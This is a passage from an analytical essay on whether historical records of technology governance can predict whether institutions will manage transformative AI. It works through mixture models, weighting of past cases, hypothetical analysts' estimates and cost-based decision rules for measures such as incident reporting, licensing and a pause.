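*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies the same formula to scientific claims that a catastrophe is very unlikely. Its example is a report that puts the risk at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

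Confidence in institutions has the same weakness. Suppose the record seems to show that they will succeed with AI 99% of the time, but there is a 5% chance that it doesn't apply, in which case they would succeed only 30% of the time. The chance of failure is

0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.0445

or about 4.5%, and most of it comes from the small chance that the record is the wrong guide. Ord and colleagues point out that the effect is symmetric. A pessimist who is 99% sure of failure should also move towards the middle.

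Medical statisticians use mixtures too. *WOW* (2025) describes the weight on the historical part as a prior belief that the old and new data are compatible. *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026) treats the two parts as competing models, one that uses the historical data and one that leaves them out. As new data arrive, the weight shifts towards whichever model fits them better.

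That last step can raise the estimate above the 58% ceiling. Suppose we observe a development in AI governance that is twice as likely if the past pattern applies as if it doesn't. The odds that the pattern applies rise from 2:3 to 4:3, which raises t to 57% and the estimate to 59%. The ceiling is the most that a perfect record of older cases could achieve while t and p(new) stay the same. A perfect record might be a reason to raise them if it covered technologies so varied that success plainly did not depend on their details, but the real record is neither perfect nor that varied.

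The transfer weight and t are two ways to express the same doubt. If an analyst multiplies every case by 0.2 because AI is different, and then sets t at 0.4 for the same reason, they have discounted the record twice.

### One question for three analysts

Before using the formulas, the analysts need a question with a stated level of harm and a date:

*If transformative AI arrives by 2040, will rules, institutions or agreements keep the number of people killed by AI systems, or by people using them as weapons, below one million worldwide in the ten years after it arrives?*

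A panel chosen in advance decides whether and when such AI has arrived. It counts a low death toll as a success only if it can name what governance did to keep the toll low. The chance of "no" therefore includes the chance of a harmless decade that owed nothing to governance, so it is not the same as the chance of a disaster.

Three hypothetical analysts accept the same record of ten cases, eight of which passed a comparable test. The optimist sees AI as a normal technology that institutions can adapt to. The pessimist expects a first failure that nobody could repair. The third analyst is undecided. All three correct the record for correlation, use Laplace's rule to calculate p(past) from the result, and then apply the mixture.

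| Input | Optimist | Undecided | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between past cases (ρ) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Effective number of cases | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Success if the past pattern applies, p(past) | 72% | 67% | 64% |
| Chance that it applies (t) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Success if it doesn't, p(new) | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| **Estimate** | **67%** | **45%** | **15%** |

For the undecided analyst the steps are:

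1. Ten cases with a correlation of 0.3 count as 2.7, and 80% of these, or 2.16, are successes.
2. Laplace's rule gives p(past) = (2.16 + 1) ÷ (2.7 + 2), or 67%.
3. The mixture gives 0.4 × 0.67 + 0.6 × 0.3, or 45%.

We can measure how far the record moved each estimate by repeating the calculation without it. Laplace's rule then gives 50% for p(past), and the estimates are 50% for the optimist, 38% for the undecided analyst and 14% for the pessimist. Although all three did the arithmetic correctly, the same ten cases raised their estimates by 17, 7 and 1 percentage points respectively. These increases correspond to likelihood ratios of about 2.1, 1.3 and 1.1.

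The next table shows what happens when an analyst changes one input and keeps the others.

| Input changed | Optimist (67%) takes the pessimist's value | Undecided (45%) takes the pessimist's or the optimist's | Pessimist (15%) takes the optimist's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 61% | 44% or 47% | 16% |
| Chance that the past pattern applies | 52% | 34% or 60% | 53% |
| Success if it doesn't | 59% | 33% or 57% | 51% |

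The chance that the past pattern applies has the largest effect on both the optimist's and the pessimist's estimates. For the pessimist, p(new) matters almost as much, because it carries nine tenths of the weight in that estimate. The correlation between past cases has little effect on either estimate. So people trying to resolve a disagreement like this should focus mostly on whether the causes of past success carry over, and on how well institutions would do if they don't.

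Collecting more cases would move the estimate even less. If historians added 90 cases with the same success rate and correlation, the undecided analyst's estimate would rise from 44.9% to 45.4%.

Suppose that stricter scoring counts only three of the ten existing cases as successes, close to the three in eleven that met the standard of prevention in the earlier count. The optimist's estimate drops from 67% to 38%, the undecided analyst's from 45% to 33%, and the pessimist's from 15% to 13%. The estimate falls furthest for the people who rely most on the record, so they have the most reason to check the scoring before they cite it.

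The choice of formula changes the results only slightly. If each of the three analysts instead uses their value of t as a transfer weight, with a starting view centred on their p(new) and given the weight of four cases, they get 65%, 41% and 13%.

### Where transfer weights could come from

Even in medicine, according to *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials*, the main criticism of the power prior is that the weight is hard to choose. Statisticians can try to learn it from the new patients' results, but this works imperfectly. Shen (2023), in *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior*, proved that in a common family of models the learned weight falls towards zero if old and new data differ at all. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) shows that the weight does not settle at 1 even when the data sets agree. Reznik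 considers the fall towards zero harmless, because a tiny share of a huge data set can still be worth several cases, but considers the failure to reach 1 a loss. For transformative AI, there are no results yet from which to learn a weight.

The simplest substitute is to ask experts how many past cases of a certain kind they would give up to learn how one attempt to govern a technology just like AI turned out. An expert who would give up five attempts to regulate consumer products in effect assigns each of them a weight of 0.2. The experts can answer separately, without being told which cases succeeded.

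The weight can also come from comparing causes. In the earlier example of four conditions that each have a 70% chance of being present for AI, the weight would be about a quarter if the past success needed all four, and close to 1 if any one was enough. Experts who agree on these probabilities can therefore choose very different weights if they disagree about which conditions were necessary.

Reznik suggests checking these judgements by estimating D from the differences between historical studies. If institutions succeeded 80% of the time with consumer products but 50% of the time with weapons, success rates can differ by 30 points between technologies, and the formula gives a weight of about 0.2 for ten cases. A weight of 0.9 would imply that AI resembles consumer products much more closely than weapons do.

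History can also help estimate t. An analyst could forecast how nuclear weapons would turn out using only the record of technologies governed by 1945, then check how far off the forecast was. The same test would work for the internet in 1990 or gene editing in 2012. The share of these forecasts that came close would be a rough base rate for t. That rate would be too high if AI is a bigger break with the past than any of those technologies, and people who already know the outcomes would find it hard to make the forecasts fairly.

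Drug regulation provides a model for reporting the result. In January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration published draft guidance on trials that "borrow" from earlier data. Hogan Lovells' *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials*, a law firm's summary, says that companies must look systematically for all relevant data, including unfavourable studies, justify its relevance, and state how many cases the borrowed data is worth. *Incorporating historical controls in clinical trials with longitudinal outcomes* adds the precaution of repeating the analysis with several fixed weights. An analyst of AI governance could do all of this. The undecided analyst, for example, could report that the ten cases count for about as much as one case like AI, since 0.4 × 2.7 is about 1.1.

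### The objection that the numbers only dress up judgement

A critic could accept every formula here and still object that nobody has measured t, so writing 0.4 in place of "I'm not sure the past applies" adds no knowledge and may make a hunch look like a calculation. That danger is real, because newspapers would quote the 45% and leave out the inputs. Davidson's 2021 forecast shows how much the inputs can matter. Its central estimate was an 8% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2036, but other plausible inputs gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

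*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers a similar objection by comparing AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. The engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on, so the difference in objectivity between their warnings and warnings about AI is one of degree. Because doing nothing is also a choice, risk managers often have to work with imprecise and contested figures drawn from experts' judgement.

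This reply shows that people can't avoid rough judgements, but not that they should express them as numbers. The better argument for numbers is that they make the judgement easier to criticise. An optimist who says "institutions have always adapted" is mostly making a claim about AI, though it sounds like one about history, and having to write t = 0.8 makes this clear. The optimist also has to apply the same 0.8 to failures such as asbestos and leaded petrol. A pessimist who dismisses the ozone treaty because AI is unprecedented, but cites the Soviet germ weapons programme as a warning, has to write down two different weights and defend the difference.

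The critic is right about the final figure, which deserves much less trust than the comparison between inputs. An honest report would round it, give the range that reasonable inputs produce, and list the inputs beside it. An analyst can still cheat by choosing the answer first and then looking for inputs that produce it. Challenging a single input can expose this. If the analyst concedes that t should be 0.4 instead of 0.8, then finds a reason to raise p(new) so that the estimate stays at 67%, the formula was not determining the estimate.

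## Deciding what to do when the estimate stays disputed

Governments have to decide what to do about AI while people still disagree about the estimate. They can misread the track record even if everyone has counted it correctly, because most past successes followed deliberate effort. Legislatures passed laws, inspectors visited plants and rival states negotiated treaties. The record is therefore much weaker evidence about what happens when people wait than about what happens when they act.

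### Success given effort

The overall chance of success combines two cases:

P(success) = P(effort) × P(success, given effort) + P(no effort) × P(success, given no effort)

Suppose institutions succeed 70% of the time when they make a serious effort and 20% of the time when they don't, and there is an even chance they will make one with AI. The overall chance of success is then 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 45%. Anyone who quotes 70% as the chance that things will go well is assuming that institutions will make the effort. That figure can't support an argument that governments can relax, because if they did, the chance would be 20%. The reader who raised asteroids in response to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* warned against the same mistake, pointing out that even if we were sure to deflect any asteroid, somebody would still have to do it.

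The gap between 70% and 20% may also misstate how much effort raises the chance of success. It is too large if governments try hardest where success looks easy, and too small if they try hardest where the danger is worst. Forecasts can also affect the effort itself, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out. If legislators relaxed because of a hopeful forecast, and the chance of a serious effort fell from 50% to 20%, the chance of success would fall from 45% to 30%.

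ITIF partly avoids this error in its argument against stringent regulation, because it expects evolving rules, not luck, to keep AI manageable. But some of the rules behind the good record were strict and unpopular. Bommasani and colleagues note that the American government required seat belts in new cars over the car industry's opposition, and that 65% of Americans in a 1984 poll opposed laws requiring people to wear them. To use this history against strict rules for AI, ITIF would have to show that milder rules would have worked about as well. An article in Quartz makes a similar comparison but stresses that making air travel safe was not "easy or fast".

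People who cite history to argue for a pause can make the same mistake. AI Impacts argues that a long halt to AI progress could be quite undramatic, as the halt in American reactor building was, but concedes that successful bans took a concerted effort. Its cases support the claim that a pause could hold if governments committed to one, but they are much weaker evidence that governments will commit.

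The effort required might also be greater this time. Matthew Barnett and another critic, Nora Belrose, fear that an indefinite pause would need something like a global police state, because research could move abroad and better algorithms might eventually let people build advanced AI on a personal computer. AI Impacts replies that innovation depends on a few clusters of skilled people, which rarely move to another country when regulation crushes them. This reply is reasonable for a pause of a few decades, while development still needs large teams and many chips. If Barnett and Belrose are right about personal computers, ordinary past restrictions are poor evidence about a permanent ban.

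### Whether disputed probabilities can justify restrictions

Narayanan and Kapoor object to using estimates of extinction risk to justify restrictions, because a government that limits people's freedom owes them a better explanation than a forecaster's hunch. The explanation matters even more when a restriction burdens some people more than others. A ban on openly releasing AI models, for example, would burden particular companies and users because of a speculative future risk.

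They also doubt that a forecaster's past accuracy could replace an explanation. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. By their calculation, a standard scoring rule would need about a hundred million forecasts from each to show reliably who was better. That assumes the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough, which is still 200 times as many as Tetlock's tournament posed. The difference between the forecasters matters for policy because, with billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk could seem to justify stopping AI development, while a one-in-a-million risk might not.

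The difficulty with this position is that inaction also imposes risks on people. A company could reasonably reject a ban on its dangerous experiment, but someone who never agreed to the experiment could also reasonably reject the risk. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) adds that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect certain risks systematically, and points to the debates over tobacco. It concludes that the first aim of regulation should be to help people identify, study and discuss the risks.

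Narayanan and Kapoor could accept most of that, since they also want governments to gather evidence. They recommend policies that do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. A reader of their 2024 essay asked whether those policies should also do more good than harm if the risk is high. Their position has since softened a little. In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues accepted that slowing change can provide valuable time, though they object to preserving the status quo for its own sake.

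### Precaution and the example of nuclear power

The precautionary principle, which is well established in European environmental law, starts from the possible harm rather than the strength of the evidence. A government that waits for proof of an irreversible harm will get that proof too late to prevent it. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that when harm could be irreversible, a lack of scientific certainty cannot justify doing nothing. They think international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, under both this principle and the human right to life.

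*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026), which applies the precautionary principle to the legal status of AI systems, lists three conditions for invoking it. The harm must be scientifically uncertain, it must be serious or irreversible, and inaction must be riskier than proportionate prevention. Transformative AI easily meets the first two, but the third requires comparing the risks, which depends on the disputed estimate. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) describes the same problem in deciding which AI systems to protect from suffering. If we can't tell whether a system's chance of being sentient is above the chosen threshold, we can't be confident that we are applying the principle correctly.

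Precaution can also do a lot of damage, and nuclear power is the usual example. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission predicted that reactors would supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000. According to AI Impacts, their share has been about 20% since the late 1980s, and even the countries still building reactors use designs from before 1970. Regulation does not explain the whole shortfall. The commission's job included promoting nuclear power, and demand for electricity grew much more slowly after 1973 than planners expected. But much of the electricity that reactors could have supplied came from coal, which is deadlier.

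Strict AI rules could do similar hidden harm, since nobody can count the research they discourage. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that compliance costs favour large companies over start-ups, that barriers to open models concentrate power, and that badly designed limits could block defensive uses of AI. It also observes that pointing to a possible catastrophe can justify almost any amount of spending on safety. An expiry date or compulsory review would reduce the risk of keeping a bad rule for decades, but would also give companies a date to lobby towards.

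### Mixed evidence and measures that suit most forecasts

Bommasani and colleagues would let governments act on historical cases, simulations and stress tests as well as on harm that has already happened. They point out that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do terrible damage without watching one explode. Another of their examples is the Stern Review, a study of climate change for the British government, which estimated that cutting emissions would cost about 1% of world output a year, while failing to act would cost at least 5% and possibly 20%. Suppose that acting would prevent the whole loss, and that there would be no loss if the review was wrong. Acting would then be worthwhile for anyone who gave the 5% figure more than a one-in-five chance of being right, or the 20% figure more than a one-in-twenty chance.

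Simulations of AI deserve less trust than climate models because they lack well-tested physics. The approach also leaves open what to do when history looks reassuring but the simulations don't. Even the Stern Review did not end the argument about climate policy, because economists disputed how heavily it weighed harm to future generations. Some commenters on a draft of the California report objected that AI companies have been more cooperative about safety than the tobacco and oil companies it discusses.

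Governments can avoid some of these disputes by starting with measures that are worth having under most forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends that governments build technical expertise and the ability to test AI systems whether they expect transformative AI in 2030 or in 2050. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute lists "no regret" policies, including incident reporting, early warning systems and whistleblower protection. Resilience is also useful already. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that AI is becoming integral to American critical infrastructure faster than people can guard against the risks.

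These measures have drawbacks. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that handling compulsory reports of cyber incidents will cost billions of dollars over ten years, though they think the benefits are probably far greater. Companies and professionals often fail to report incidents even when the law requires it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that one resilience measure, encouraging open models, would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

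The more serious problem is that measures acceptable to everyone may be too weak against the danger that most worries pessimists. Incident reports are written after something has gone wrong, so they offer little protection against an irreparable first failure unless smaller failures give useful warning. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also concedes that many preparations may not be ready in time if the shortest forecasts are right. These measures are a sensible minimum, but governments still have to decide whether to do more.

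### When a precaution becomes worthwhile

Let p be the probability that governance fails, with serious harm as the result, if a government takes no new measures. A measure that costs C and removes a share r of that risk is better than doing nothing when

p > C ÷ (r × L)

where L is the loss from a failure. This p is not simply 100% minus the earlier analysts' estimates, because they counted a harmless decade as a failure if governance had done nothing to bring it about.

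Suppose, with invented figures, that a failure would cost 1,000 units and that a government can choose one of three measures:

- Incident reporting and outside testing cost 1 unit and remove 10% of the risk.
- Licensing the largest models costs 40 units and removes 40% of the risk.
- A long pause costs 300 units and removes 80% of the risk.

The table adds the cost of each measure to the expected loss that remains, with the lowest total in bold.

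| Measure | p = 5% | p = 30% | p = 50% | p = 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 50 | 300 | 500 | 700 |
| Reporting and testing | **46** | 271 | 451 | 631 |
| Licensing | 70 | **220** | **340** | 460 |
| Long pause | 310 | 360 | 400 | **440** |

Reporting and testing are better than doing nothing once p exceeds 1%, so even a confident optimist might support them. Licensing becomes the best choice above 13%, and a pause above 65%. Once p exceeds 37.5%, a pause is better than doing nothing, so at 50% a campaigner could truthfully show this while overlooking that licensing would be better still.

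A more precise estimate of p is worth paying for only if it could change the choice. Someone who thinks p is 20% and someone who thinks it is 60% should both choose licensing, so they don't need to settle their dispute first. But if p is equally likely to be 5% or 30%, finding out which could change the choice. Without the answer, the government should choose licensing, at an expected cost of 145 units. With the answer, it could choose the best measure in either case, and the average cost would fall to 133 units, so it should pay up to 12 units for the research.

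The effectiveness of a measure can matter as much as p, the chance of failure. If licensing removed only 20% of the risk, it would be better than reporting and testing only if p reached 39%. If it increased the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect of most attempts to restrict who can have powerful AI, no value of p would justify it. Two people who agree on p can still disagree about licensing, and studying what licences achieve would help them more than another forecast of catastrophe.

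A large enough loss can outweigh every other factor. If a failure caused a loss of a million units instead of 1,000, the pause would be the best choice whenever p exceeded 0.065%. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. The table is most useful for large but limited disasters. For extinction, the choice depends mainly on how much people value future generations, which they may never agree on.

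Some decision rules avoid choosing a single value of p. *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI* (2025) recommends the policy with the best result under the worst plausible set of probabilities, and concludes that this rule favours stricter policies. If the estimates run from 5% to 70%, the rule selects the pause, because at 70% the pause costs 440 units and licensing costs 460. One extreme forecaster could therefore decide the policy, since if the highest plausible estimate were 60%, the rule would select licensing, at 400 units against 420 for the pause.

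*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) uses a less fragile rule. It tests climate policies against 100 differently built models and selects the policy with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse a policy does than the best policy for that model. Here, across estimates from 5% to 70%, the largest regret is 24 units for licensing, 191 for reporting and testing, and 264 for the pause, so the rule favors licensing. The rule still needs a range of estimates, but it gives extreme optimists and extreme pessimists a more equal influence over the result.

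### Questions for anyone who cites the track record

1. How did you find these cases, and what counterexamples did the same search turn up?
2. What level of harm counts as a success, and by what date?
3. What did governance do to produce the result, and could luck have produced it instead?
4. Which conditions did the result depend on, and does AI meet them?
5. Do you discount failures such as asbestos as heavily as successes such as the ozone treaty?
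6. How many of your cases are really the same institution or the same event counted again?
7. What chance of success would you give if the past pattern doesn't apply to AI, and what evidence about AI supports that figure?
8. How far would your estimate move if the record had been the opposite?
9. Does your estimate assume a serious effort, and if so, who is going to make it?
10. What would you do differently if your estimate were 20 percentage points higher or lower?
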